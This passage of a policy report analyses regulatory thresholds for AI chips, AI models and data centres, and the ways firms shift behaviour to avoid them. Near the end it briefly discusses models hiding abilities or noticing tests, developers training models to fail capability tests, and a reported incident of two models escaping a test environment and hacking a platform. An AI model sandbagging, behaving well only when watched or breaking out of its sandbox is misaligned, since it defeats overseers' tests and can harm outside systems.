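| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Under the 2023 limits, restricted in April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Over the 2023 limits, case-by-case review since January 2026 |

The A800 is hard to explain by anything except the rule. Nvidia sold the A100 at full speed in other countries during the same months, so the A800 was probably not just a weaker version sold at a lower price, as chipmakers often offer. Its slower links made it worse for buyers and did not obviously make it cheaper to produce.

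The rule's effect on Chinese AI is less clear. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips. Some of that work would be necessary on any chip, but their approach suggests that skilled engineers could recover much of the performance lost to the slower links.

### The 2023 rule and the H20

In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the link-speed test. Its new rule was meant to catch chips below the old limits that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as Export Compliance Daily quotes it. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800. It also needed one if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls on Advanced Semiconductors*.

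The density limit was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips into the equivalent of one restricted chip, according to the law-firm summary *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. Without it, two chips with a TPP of 2,400 could replace one with 4,800. A chip of 811 square millimetres, almost exactly the size of the H100, reaches both limits at once, because its density is 5.92 when its TPP is 4,800. A smaller chip made with equally good technology reaches the same density at a lower TPP.

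A second band below these limits covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), exporters could send these chips to China without a licence, but only after notifying the Bureau and waiting 25 days for a possible objection.

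The H20, which Nvidia began selling in China within months, stayed out of both bands. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below 2,400, and its density of 2.9 is below 3.2. To reach these figures, Nvidia disabled most of the arithmetic capacity of a chip the size of the H100. The rule no longer counted link speed, and the H20's links ran at the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's product for China therefore changed in the same two respects as the rule, processing power and link speed, and a general trend in chip design would not produce that pattern.

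The rule had never counted memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory. Bandwidth matters most when a finished model is writing an answer, because the chip has to read all the parameters of a dense model to write each token. If the model has 70 billion one-byte parameters, or 70 gigabytes, the H20 can read them 57 times a second, so it can write at most 57 tokens a second for one user. The H100's limit is 48. The H20's arithmetic speed would allow more than 1,000, so the large cut in TPP makes no difference here.

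In training, the chip processes many tokens each time it reads the parameters, so arithmetic is usually the limit. The H100 is then up to 6.7 times as fast as the H20. Serving many users at once also makes arithmetic more likely to be the limit. The 2023 rule therefore reduced the training performance of a chip in China by about 85% but hardly reduced its performance on some kinds of inference. Reasoning models later made this difference more important.

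Whether that counts as displacement depends on why the H20's memory was so fast. If Nvidia gave it faster memory than the H100 to make up for the lost arithmetic, the rule shifted performance from arithmetic, which it limited, to memory speed, which it did not. But Nvidia was also fitting faster memory to its other chips, such as the H200, announced in November 2023 with 4,800 gigabytes per second. The H20's memory may therefore just reflect the technology of the day, in which case the rule failed to cover memory speed but did not cause the shift. Without any rule, Chinese companies could have bought the H100 and then the H200, which is better than the H20 at both jobs. The 2023 rule therefore still weakened the chips available to China, though by less than its drafters intended.

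The timing, the near misses, the sales in other countries and Nvidia's own statement together provide strong evidence that export limits changed Nvidia's designs. The evidence that the limits shifted ability from training to inference is only moderate.

### Bandwidth, then licences, then rented chips

The Bureau closed part of the memory gap in December 2024, when it added controls on the fast memory chips that AI processors use (Bureau of Industry and Security (2024)). These controls applied to memory sold separately but not to memory packaged with a processor, as in the H20. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use. The size of the charge is some evidence that the export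 rules led to the H20's design, since Nvidia would have lost less if the chip had many willing buyers elsewhere.

The administration reversed the decision about three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). In December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20.

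The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law in January 2026. The Bureau had presumed it would refuse licences for such chips. It now considers applications case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Sales of a product to China may not exceed half of its sales to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

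These limits show how bunching can mislead, because the regulator chose the limit to fit a product already on sale. AMD, Nvidia's main rival, had been selling its MI325X chip for more than a year when the rule came out, and the rule names the chip as an example of what the Bureau will consider. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, 1% below the limit, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, so someone who saw only those two numbers could wrongly infer that AMD had designed the chip to fit. The rule also leaves little room for another H20, because a chip qualifies only if it was on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Exporters must explain any changes to its specifications since launch.

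Chinese companies can also use chips without importing them, by renting computing from data centres abroad. In November 2026 the Bureau issued a rule to stop companies from getting around the shipping limits this way (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarises its terms. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 758 H200s. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips sold there might end up in China. It removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration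 had said it wouldn't enforce.

The new threshold counts linked data centres together to stop operators from dividing a large customer among several sites. An operator with ten unlinked sites could apparently still rent 700 H200s to Chinese companies at each, or 7,000 in all. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The rule took effect on 19 November, so any bunching just below 12 million would so far appear only in contracts that nobody outside the companies has seen.

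The Bureau's concern is good evidence that renting happens, but weaker evidence that the export rules caused it. A Chinese company with customers in Southeast Asia would want some computing there anyway. To show that the rules pushed companies to rent abroad, researchers would need figures on how much foreign computing Chinese companies rented before and after each rule change, compared with similar companies that could import chips freely. No such figures are public. Smuggling is even harder to measure. ABC News reports that senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about it on 3 December.

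Nvidia has now stopped shipping its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200 and the H20, to China. It sold $2.4 billion of them there under licence in the third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Washington had not withdrawn its approval, so sales fell without a tighter limit on the chips themselves. Anyone who compared only the sales figures with the dates of the rules could easily attribute the drop to the wrong cause.

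### Are models bunching below the thresholds?

For AI models, the test most like Ito and Sallee's would be to count how many fall just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Nobody appears to have published such a count, and it would be hard to do well.

Suppose 40 models used between 3 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About four of them would fall between 8 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ by chance. Eight or more would fall there about 4% of the time, so a researcher would need to find roughly twice the expected number before suspecting the law. This test assumes exact figures, but most developers of closed models don't publish their compute, and an outsider's estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two. A model that stopped at 9 × 10²⁴ could then appear anywhere from 4.5 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁵, so a real cluster just below 10²⁵ would appear spread across both sides of it.

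Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP doesn't show whether California's threshold influenced how much compute they used. A developer avoiding the threshold would want to finish just below it, but "less than 10²⁶" could mean 9 × 10²⁵ or 10²⁵. The statement also comes with a commercial explanation, which is that Anthropic relies heavily on reinforcement learning.

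No developer is known to have said that it kept a model below a threshold to avoid the duties. Nvidia's own account was useful evidence, but Nvidia had to tell its customers that the A800 was legal to buy. A developer that trained less to escape safety rules would gain nothing by announcing it, so silence from AI developers is weaker evidence.

Judging by the timing, the thresholds are probably not the main cause of the shifts. DeepMind was using a model's own search to train its successor in 2017, and DistilBERT dates from 2019, both years before the first of these thresholds in October 2023. For most of 2025 the United States had no such threshold in force, yet American companies moved quickly towards reasoning training and longer answers that year. This comparison is imperfect because those companies also knew about the EU's threshold.

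Commercial reasons are enough on their own to explain distillation and inference scaling. Developers also have a commercial reason to connect models to tools, because customers pay for the added abilities. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which lets the model use outside tools and data. In Epoch AI's comparison, OpenAI's o3 did much better with tools than without them. Connecting a model to tools does not add to its training compute.

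Comparing countries doesn't help much either. Chinese developers face no comparable threshold at home, yet they distil models and use long reasoning as their American rivals do, which suggests that thresholds aren't needed to explain the shift. But the chip controls could push Chinese developers in the same direction, because a company that can't buy enough chips has good reason to train with fewer operations, including by distillation. If so, part of what looks like a response to AI thresholds would be a response to export rules. The chip controls can't be the whole explanation, though, because American companies with far more chips did many of the same things.

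Any effect is most likely to appear outside the leading companies. At half of peak speed, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.6 million hours on H100 chips, or roughly $11 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The cost of complying is unlikely to decide how large a model a company trains if it spends billions on computing, but it might for a smaller European company whose whole training budget is $15 million. As computing gets cheaper, more companies of this size will reach the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, and they have the strongest reason to stay below it.

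A change in the law would also help show whether the rules caused the shifts. If the European Commission raises its compute threshold, models clustered below the old one should spread out, and a new cluster might appear below the new one. Japanese cars moved this way when the government changed its weight steps. To detect such a shift, companies would also have to report exact compute for models below the threshold, which they currently have no duty to do.

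There is strong evidence that compute thresholds leave gaps, but so far only very weak evidence that they have displaced anything. A small effect is still possible, especially on smaller developers.

### Data centres

There is a sound mechanism by which PUE limits could raise water use, but almost no evidence that they have. Local opposition, as in Uruguay, and the price of water also affect the choice of cooling system, with or without a limit.

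Germany's new public register could eventually show whether sites bunch just below the legal limits, though engineers may aim for round numbers such as 1.2 anyway. Effects on water use will be harder to isolate because the EU's A-to-G grades are due one month after the first German limits. The grades cover water as well as energy, so they give operators a reason to save water just as the German law gives them a reason to use more. If water use stayed flat, it could mean that the German limits had no effect on it or that the grades had offset their effect. Comparing German sites that opened just before and just after 1 July 2026 partly avoids this problem, because the same grades would apply to both groups.

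Among the rules that affect data centres, those on temporary gas turbines come closer to passing the tests, because Mississippi's looser rules can be compared with the stricter permit across the state line. But the comparison covers only two sites, so displacement is plausible but not established.

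## Which combinations of environmental measures hold up?

A regulator who suspects that an energy limit is raising water use can start measuring water as well. The regulator then has to decide how to combine the two measures, because that choice may affect which cooling system an operator builds. The main options are a separate limit on each burden, a separate rating for each, one weighted score, and a price on each.

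### Limits, ratings, scores and prices

Under separate limits, an operator can't make up for failing one by doing well on the other. This caps how much burden the operator can shift between the two measures but doesn't prevent the shift. Suppose the limits are a PUE of 1.4 and a WUE of 1.0, and a site has a PUE of 1.45 and a WUE of 0.2. The operator can bring its PUE down by evaporating up to five times as much water and still meet both limits. A regulator who sets the limits one at a time can also end up with a pair that no affordable design meets.

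Ratings leave readers to decide how to weigh one measure against another, so a bank that lends only to sites with good energy grades is back to using a single measure. Because grades come in steps, operators have a reason to do just enough to reach a grade, as Japanese carmakers did with weight classes. A site that already has the lowest grade can also get worse without its rating falling.

The weights in a combined score determine how much a cut in one burden offsets growth in another. One burden can therefore keep growing as long as the other shrinks enough, and operators will earn points wherever it costs them least. Critics of LEED, an American rating scheme for green buildings, long complained that a bicycle rack could earn the same single point as measures that cost much more.

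If every burden has a price, the operator pays for each unit, so its bill rises with growth and it can always save by cutting further. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, pricing every burden gives the ideal result. But a price also gives people a reason to lower the measured quantity without lowering the burden as much. In *Household Responses to Pricing Garbage by the Bag*, Fullerton and Kinnaman (1996) measured the rubbish of 75 households before and after Charlottesville, Virginia, began charging 80 cents a bag. The volume fell by 37% but the weight by only 14%, because people packed their bags more tightly. Fullerton and Kinnaman also estimated that illegal dumping accounted for 28% of the reduction.

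### One building under rival rules

Alston and colleagues modelled three cooling designs for a hypothetical data centre near Detroit: a cooling tower, dry cooling, and a hybrid of outside air and a tower. Their model shows how much the choice of design matters.

Each score in the table below is the average of a design's electricity use and on-site water use, both as percentages of the tower design's, so a lower score is better. The prices are 7 cents a kilowatt-hour for electricity and $2 a cubic metre for water.

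| Rule | Design that does best |
|---|---|
| Lowest PUE | Hybrid |
| Lowest WUE | Dry cooling |
| Lowest total water, including power plants | Dry cooling |
| Limits of 1.6 for PUE and 2.0 for WUE | Hybrid (the only one that passes) |
| Limits of 1.6 for PUE and 0.5 for WUE | None passes |
| Score with equal weights | Dry cooling |
| Score with 60% of the weight on electricity | Hybrid |
| Price on electricity and on-site water | Hybrid |

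The hybrid uses less electricity than the tower, less water on site and less water at the power plants. A regulator with both energy and water figures can therefore reject the tower without deciding how to weigh water against energy. PUE alone wouldn't justify rejecting it, because the design with the lower PUE might have used far more water.

Choosing between the hybrid and dry cooling does require a judgement. Dry cooling saves about 1.07 million cubic metres of water a year in total but uses 1.30 terawatt-hours more electricity, or roughly 1,200 kilowatt-hours for every cubic metre saved. Large modern plants that desalinate seawater by forcing it through a membrane need about 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre. The extra electricity that dry cooling uses to save one cubic metre could therefore desalinate 300 to 400 cubic metres. Pumping that water up 1,000 metres to an inland site would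 add only about 4 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre.

Detroit sits beside the Great Lakes and has no reason to desalinate seawater, and a town in a drought can't build a desalination plant in one summer. The model's assumptions also favour the hybrid. But desalinating the 2.99 million cubic metres that dry cooling saves on site would take about 12 gigawatt-hours. Dry cooling would use less energy than the hybrid plus desalination only if its PUE were within about 0.007 of the hybrid's, and in the model it is 0.74 higher.

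Simulations by Zhang and colleagues showed that liquid cooling with hot water can close that gap completely, in which case dry cooling saves both water and energy. A regulator who recommended evaporative cooling based on the Michigan figures would be giving bad advice to the builder of a site with hot-water cooling.

### What the weights and prices hide

With equal weights, dry cooling scores slightly better than the hybrid, at 67.5 against 69.6 (lower is better). But these weights count a cubic metre of water as equivalent to about 480 kilowatt-hours, more than a hundred times the energy needed to desalinate it, so they are less neutral than they look. Few people who agreed to a fifty-fifty split would have chosen that figure on purpose.

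The result also depends on the baseline. If the score set dry cooling at 100% instead of the tower, the hybrid's on-site water would be about 1,500%, because dry cooling uses so little. Electricity would then need about 98% of the weight for the hybrid to win. Whoever picks the baseline can therefore decide the result while appearing to discuss only the weights.

Pricing water and electricity makes the trade-off between them explicit, but the water price has to cover what power plants consume as well as what the data centre uses. With electricity at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, dry cooling becomes cheaper to run than the hybrid once on-site water costs about $30 a cubic metre. If power plants paid the same price for their water and passed it on in electricity bills, that threshold would rise to about $85. Between those two prices, a charge on the data centre's water alone would push the operator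 into dry cooling even though the hybrid would be cheaper once power plants' water was counted. The switch would also increase power plants' water consumption by 1.93 million cubic metres, nearly two-thirds of what the site saved.

A single price or weight also treats every cubic metre of water alike. Alston and colleagues tried spreading the three developments proposed for southeast Michigan across the west, centre and southeast of the state. Total water use stayed practically the same, but the largest rise in the share of available water consumed in any river basin fell from 6.7 to 2.8 percentage points. PUE, WUE and total water would all stay practically the same, so a regulator needs a measure of local scarcity to capture the difference.

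### The Cluster Rule

The United States tested joint limits on its paper industry. When mills bleached wood pulp with chlorine gas to make white paper, they produced chloroform, furans and traces of dioxin, some of which went into the air and some into rivers. The EPA normally writes air and water rules separately, but in 1998 it issued both together for this industry, in what it called the Cluster Rule, so that mills could plan one set of changes to meet all the limits.

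Gray and Shadbegian (2015), in *Multimedia Pollution Regulation and Environmental Performance*, compared what the EPA expected with what happened. Of about 490 mills, 155 had to meet strict new limits on toxic air pollution, and 96 of those also had to meet limits on toxic water pollution. The air limits took effect in April 2001, and the water limits took effect when each mill renewed its water permit. Gray and Shadbegian followed about 150 mills from 1991 to 2009 and compared the regulated ones with pulp mills that the strict limits didn't cover.

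| Pollutant | Cut the EPA expected | Cut at mills under both sets of limits | Cut at mills under air limits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloroform | 99% | 99% in air, 96% in water | Little reliable change |
| Toxic air pollutants | 59% | 17% to 30% | No reliable change |
| VOCs | 49% | 36% to 58% | 15% to 52% |
| Particulates | 37% | No reliable change | No reliable change |

The ranges come from two methods of comparison. The lower figures come from comparing each mill only with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between mills, so they deserve more weight.

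Chloroform shows no sign of moving between air and water, since it almost disappeared from both. This is probably because mills stopped using chlorine gas and so made very little chloroform in the first place, whereas a scrubber leaves waste to dispose of. Limits on both air and water favour this kind of change, because a mill that moves its pollution from air to water fails the water limit. Gray and Shadbegian also found that mills that released unexpectedly little chloroform into the air tended to release unexpectedly little into water, with a correlation of more than 0.8 between the two.

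But mills had already made much of the change before the rule took effect. Their dioxin discharges fell from 70 grams a year in 1992 to 15 in 1995, while the EPA expected the rule to remove only another 11 grams a year. By 1991, 36 states had dioxin standards, and the public was pressing mills to stop using chlorine. The Cluster Rule may mostly have made the slowest mills catch up. Some mills may have acted early because they expected the rule, in which case the comparison understates the rule's effect.

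One result looks like displacement, but the evidence for it is weak. Total toxic releases to air, water and land rose by 44% relative to uncovered mills at mills that faced only the air limits, and hardly changed at mills that faced both the air and water limits. One would expect this pattern if an air limit alone pushed pollution elsewhere and a second limit stopped it. However, releases into the air didn't fall at the mills with only the air limits. The estimate is a 15% rise, too uncertain to distinguish from no change, so there is no measured drop in air pollution to account for a rise elsewhere. The margin of error on the 44% runs from about 2% to a doubling, and the other method gives a 29% rise that could be chance. Gray and Shadbegian mention the increase without investigating it, and they don't report toxic releases to water and land separately, apart from chloroform in water.

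The joint rule therefore worked very well on the pollutant it aimed at, which made up only about 3% of the mills' toxic releases by weight, but achieved less on the rest. The EPA also hoped that issuing the limits together would make them cheaper to meet. An earlier study that Gray and Shadbegian cite found that the agency had overestimated capital costs by 30% to 100%. But nobody can observe what separate rules would have cost, so the study can't show how much of that difference, if any, came from combining them.

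### One permit for the whole plant

The European Union went further in 1996 by requiring large industrial plants to get a single permit covering their effects on air, water and land, their waste and their energy use. Its Industrial Emissions Directive now applies this system to about 50,000 installations. Regulators base the permits on each industry's "best available techniques", which experts from governments, companies and environmental groups agree on. A technique counts as best only if it protects the environment as a whole, so one that cleans the air by polluting a river may not qualify.

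In 2006 the European Commission published a method for comparing techniques that do well on different burdens. Experts list everything each option emits and consumes, then convert the emissions into seven kinds of impact, such as global warming, acidification and toxicity to people. If one option is better on everything, as the hybrid is against the tower, the choice is easy. If not, the experts have to use their judgement, because the method shows the trade-off but doesn't set how much of one impact offsets another.

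Limiting air and water pollution together can prevent the shift from air to water that Gibson found in American factories. European standards adopted in 2017 for large power plants limit both chimney emissions and the metals in wastewater from the scrubbers that clean the exhaust, so an operator that installs a scrubber has to meet both limits.

Local authorities still negotiate many details of an integrated permit, and they can allow looser limits where the cost of compliance would be out of proportion to the benefit. The permits also generally can't limit carbon dioxide from plants in the EU's carbon market, where companies have to hand in an allowance for every tonne they emit. If cleaning equipment uses a lot of power, the carbon market has to cover the resulting emissions. In effect, Europe combines limits on local pollution with a price on carbon.

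The design is promising, but there is little evidence of how well it works. The European Commission's 2020 evaluation concluded that the directive had cut air pollution substantially, had done less for water, and had contributed little to the efficient use of resources. The fall in air pollution doesn't show that the permits prevented displacement, and the weaker results for water could reflect either some displacement or less effective limits. The system covers nearly all large plants in the industries concerned, so there are few similar plants outside it for comparison. Researchers could compare plants just above and just below its size thresholds, but nobody seems to have studied these permits the way Gibson studied the Clean Air Act.

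Data centres aren't one of the industries on the directive's list, but a site needs a permit if its generators can burn fuel at a rate of 50 megawatts or more. Many large sites exceed that with their backup engines alone. For these sites, Europe already regulates a burden that PUE and WUE don't measure.

### The European label

Europe has chosen separate ratings for the data centres themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) came out on 21 September. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had two months to object, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). By early December there was no sign that either had objected.

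Every data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment will get an electronic label showing its energy and water grades by 15 August 2027, and a new one each year. Linklaters reports that the July draft required a water usage effectiveness (WUE) of 0.10 or less for an A in water and gave a G to any site above 1.00. The July draft kept the energy scale from the European Commission's March draft.

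| Energy grade | PUE |
|---|---|
| A | up to 1.15 |
| B | above 1.15, up to 1.25 |
| C | above 1.25, up to 1.35 |
| D | above 1.35, up to 1.5 |
| E | above 1.5, up to 1.7 |
| F | above 1.7, up to 1.9 |
| G | above 1.9 |

On these scales, the Michigan tower would get an F for energy and a G for water, the hybrid would get an E and a G, and dry cooling would get a G for energy and just miss an A for water. The two grades show that dry cooling saves water but uses more energy. They leave out most of the difference between the tower and the hybrid, because both get a G for water even though the hybrid uses only half as much on site.

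The label also shows where a site's energy comes from, whether it helps to pay for new power plants, whether it can adjust its demand to suit the grid, and how ready it is to reuse waste heat. None of these affects the two grades.

The trade association CCIA's *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (2026) argues that seeking a better water grade could push operators towards cooling that uses more energy and causes more carbon emissions. CCIA represents technology companies, which have an interest in looser ratings, but this trade-off is real. However, readers could see the higher energy use in the label's energy grade. CCIA is wrong to say that the scheme forces operators to make the trade-off, because the label sets no minimum grades and new sites with liquid cooling can often do well on both.

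CCIA also objects that sites in Finland and southern Spain are graded on the same scale. An accompanying document puts PUE in the context of local weather, but the weather doesn't change the grade. Whether that is a flaw depends on the label's purpose. The grid still has to supply every kilowatt-hour wasted in Spain, and a common scale could steer new sites to cooler places. But the operator of an existing site can't move it, and in a hot, dry climate, evaporating more water is one of the few ways left to improve the energy grade.

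### Certificates and the number of measures

The energy-source indicator is easier to improve without changing anything physical. A guarantee of origin certifies that an amount of renewable electricity entered the grid, and companies can buy it separately from the power itself. In the July draft, the basic indicator accepts certificates from any electricity market area connected to the data centre's own and doesn't require the electricity to be generated when the data centre uses it. A Dutch site could cover its electricity use on a windless December night with certificates for German solar power generated in July. Mereu (2026) criticises this part of the scheme in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*. According to Linklaters, the label separately reports a stricter indicator that requires matching times and new power plants, but a buyer who looks only at the basic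 figure can't tell whether a site meets those requirements.

*EU delays data center sustainability label after heavy criticism* (Giordano and Pollet, 2026) reports that the Commission also postponed the label in June amid a disagreement over nuclear power. The July draft added a separate indicator that recognises nuclear energy. CCIA now complains that it leaves out other low-carbon sources, such as geothermal energy and power from batteries.

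Adding measures leaves fewer ways to shift burdens onto unmeasured quantities, but somebody has to collect and check the data for each one. Consultants to the Commission proposed a broader label that would have required up to 20 indicators missing from the EU's database, according to the Uptime Institute (2026), a company that advises and certifies data centres and argued for a simpler label. Besides saving paperwork, a simpler label makes buyers less likely to pick a few indicators and ignore the rest, as most would with 20.

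Outsiders may also struggle to check for displacement. The law firm Philip Lee notes that the March draft kept each site's reported figures confidential unless they appeared on the label. To find out whether sites with better energy grades use more water in total, a researcher would need those confidential figures or figures from a country that publishes its own, as Germany has started to do.

The Commission must review the scheme by the end of 2028 and may then consider a single combined score. If it does, it will face the problem of choosing weights and baselines that the Michigan designs illustrate. Requiring a minimum grade on each measure for a good combined score would limit how much water an operator could trade for energy, but operators could still trade one for the other above that minimum.

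Limits may come sooner. ManagEnergy reports that the Commission plans to propose minimum performance standards between April and June 2027, drawing on a two-year study that began in early 2026. The proposal would therefore appear before the study finishes and before the first labels in August 2027. The Commission will have data that operators have been reporting to the EU database since 2024, but it would be choosing limits before seeing how operators respond to being graded on energy and water together.

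## Which combinations of measures could hold up for AI models?

A regulator worried that developers can get around a training-compute threshold through distillation or inference scaling could add a second measure. How well that works depends on whether duties apply to models that cross either threshold or only to those that cross both.

Suppose there are 10 dangerous models and 200 harmless ones. Each of two measures misses 30% of the dangerous models and wrongly covers 5% of the harmless ones, and the two measures' mistakes are independent.

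| Rule | Dangerous models covered (of 10) | Harmless models covered (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| One measure alone | 7 | 10 |
| Duties begin if a model crosses either line | 9.1 | 19.5 |
| Duties begin only if it crosses both | 4.9 | 0.5 |

A rule that covers only models above both thresholds exempts nearly all the harmless models, but also half of the dangerous ones. It is also cheaper to avoid than a rule that covers models above either threshold. If staying under one threshold costs a developer $3 million and staying under the other costs $8 million, avoiding the first rule costs $3 million and avoiding the second costs $11 million.

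A second measure helps most when it covers models that the first one misses, but measures often fail on the same models. If a small company distils a cheap model from the answers of a rival's model, the new model will have low training compute and few parameters, and the company will have little revenue. A rule that counted all three could still miss the model.

### Counting more computation

Lawmakers could begin by counting training compute more fully. The EU already counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data. Pistillo and Villalobos would also assume that distillation cuts the compute needed by up to a factor of ten, which would extend the rule to any distilled model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. That much computation costs about $1.1 million on H100 chips at $2 an hour, so the rule would reach many small companies. If distillation cuts compute only by a factor of 2.5,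 a distilled model needs about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match an ordinary model at the EU threshold, and the rule would unnecessarily cover many weaker models.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists cases where computation is harder to count. Training runs often fail partway and restart from a saved copy, so the developer does some of the computation twice. If models come to learn continuously while people use them, much of their inference will also be training. A covered model might discover a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a small model below the threshold. American states could settle these questions differently, so a developer could have duties for a model in one state but not in another.

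A law that measures only training leaves out what happens afterwards, so a regulator could also measure inference capacity, meaning the chips a company uses to run models. The American export rule of November 2026 already does something similar for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Cloud companies could keep the records, and Ansari cites a proposal that they verify their customers' identities, as banks do. This is easier for training, where a few large customers book chips for long periods, than for inference, which consists of many small, often automated requests.

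A capacity measure would cover a company that serves a distilled model to millions of people. It would miss an open model run on somebody's own hardware and an attacker who needs only a few good answers. A large customer could also avoid it by renting a little from each of several cloud companies, unless those companies pooled their records.

### Testing what a model can do

A test of dangerous abilities measures danger more directly than any count of computation, and EU law formally starts from ability. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which assessors should judge with suitable technical tools and benchmarks. Training compute above the threshold only creates a presumption that the model has them. In principle, the developer of a small distilled model that matched the best models would have to notify the Commission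 even if nobody had designated the model. But the article specifies no benchmark or score, so in practice compute decides nearly every case.

A rule based on test scores would create a new target. Developers usually want high scores, and many train on questions similar to those in well-known benchmarks, which can make a model look better than it is. If a high score brought legal duties, some developers would want a low one. They could remove dangerous material from the training data, as the regulator wants. They could also train the model to fail or refuse questions that look like the test, while a user who rephrases the question or fine-tunes the model still gets the answer. Both methods lower the score equally, but only the first makes the model safer, which is the distortion Baker described.

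A developer could also test badly, by giving the model no tools and little computation for each answer, or it could rely on luck. Suppose duties begin when a model gets at least 50 answers right on a 100-question test, and a model would average 55. It will score below 50 by chance about 13% of the time. A developer that could run the test five times, with fresh questions each time, and submit only the lowest score would escape the duties about half the time.

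Models can also respond to being tested. In 2026, some system cards, in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks, reported signs that models knew when they were being tested. This is a serious problem for tests of behaviour, because a model may behave well only when it notices a test. It is less of a problem for tests of ability, where the model would have to hold back on purpose. But a model that hides an ability gives the same wrong answers as one that lacks it, so the tester may not be able to tell them apart.

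Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that using dangerous abilities as the trigger would give developers a reason not to look for them. Governments learn much of what they know about these abilities from the developers. A regulator can avoid this problem by using another measure, such as compute or spending, to decide who must run tests, and using the test results only to decide what further duties follow. Having outside testers use unpublished questions would make scores harder to manipulate, and so would testing at the largest inference budget a provider allows, which Caparelli Piochi proposes. These measures all require staff and computing power.

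The European Commission's research centre assembled a pool of experts from September 2024 to June 2025 to work out how to classify AI models, and published six reports (European Commission, 2025). One of them, Vanschoren's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025), is about benchmarks, but the Commission has not yet turned any benchmark into a legal test.

### Users and revenue

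Distillation and inference scaling don't help a developer get around a count of users, because a service has the same number of users whichever model runs it. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, reports that the EU designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. The law's strictest duties apply to online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. ChatGPT would keep all of these duties even if OpenAI swapped in a distilled model.

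User numbers are a useful measure for harms that grow with popularity, such as misleading advice to millions of people, but a poor guide to whether a model could help one person build a weapon. They also miss dangers that arise before release. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that in July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

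California's SB 53 combines compute with revenue. Every developer above the compute threshold has the basic duties, but only those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish a full safety framework and follow it. The law's fines apply only to these larger companies.

SB 53 is therefore a "both" rule for its heaviest duties. The revenue test exempts young companies but doesn't extend the law to models below the compute threshold. A company that distils a strong model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP has no duties under the law, however much it earns. The revenue test also exempts companies with plenty of money but few sales. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling a product.

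Revenue is at least expensive to manipulate. Suppose the larger duties cost a company $5 million a year and it keeps 30 cents of profit on each dollar of sales. Turning away $17 million of sales would cost it about as much as complying, so only companies that would otherwise exceed the threshold by less than that have a reason to hold back. Others could delay a few invoices until January, but that works for only a year or so if the company keeps growing.

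### The EU's power to designate

The EU AI Act is closer to an "either" rule, because the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold. It must consider the seven criteria in the Act's Annex XIII, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or its estimated cost, duration or energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
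- benchmark results and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

A distilled model will usually score low on parameters and compute, and often on data, but the other criteria can still identify it. Inference scaling isn't on the list by name, but it could show up in the evaluations. The European Commission also says that autonomy or tool use can be the deciding factor for models behind AI agents, though it calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

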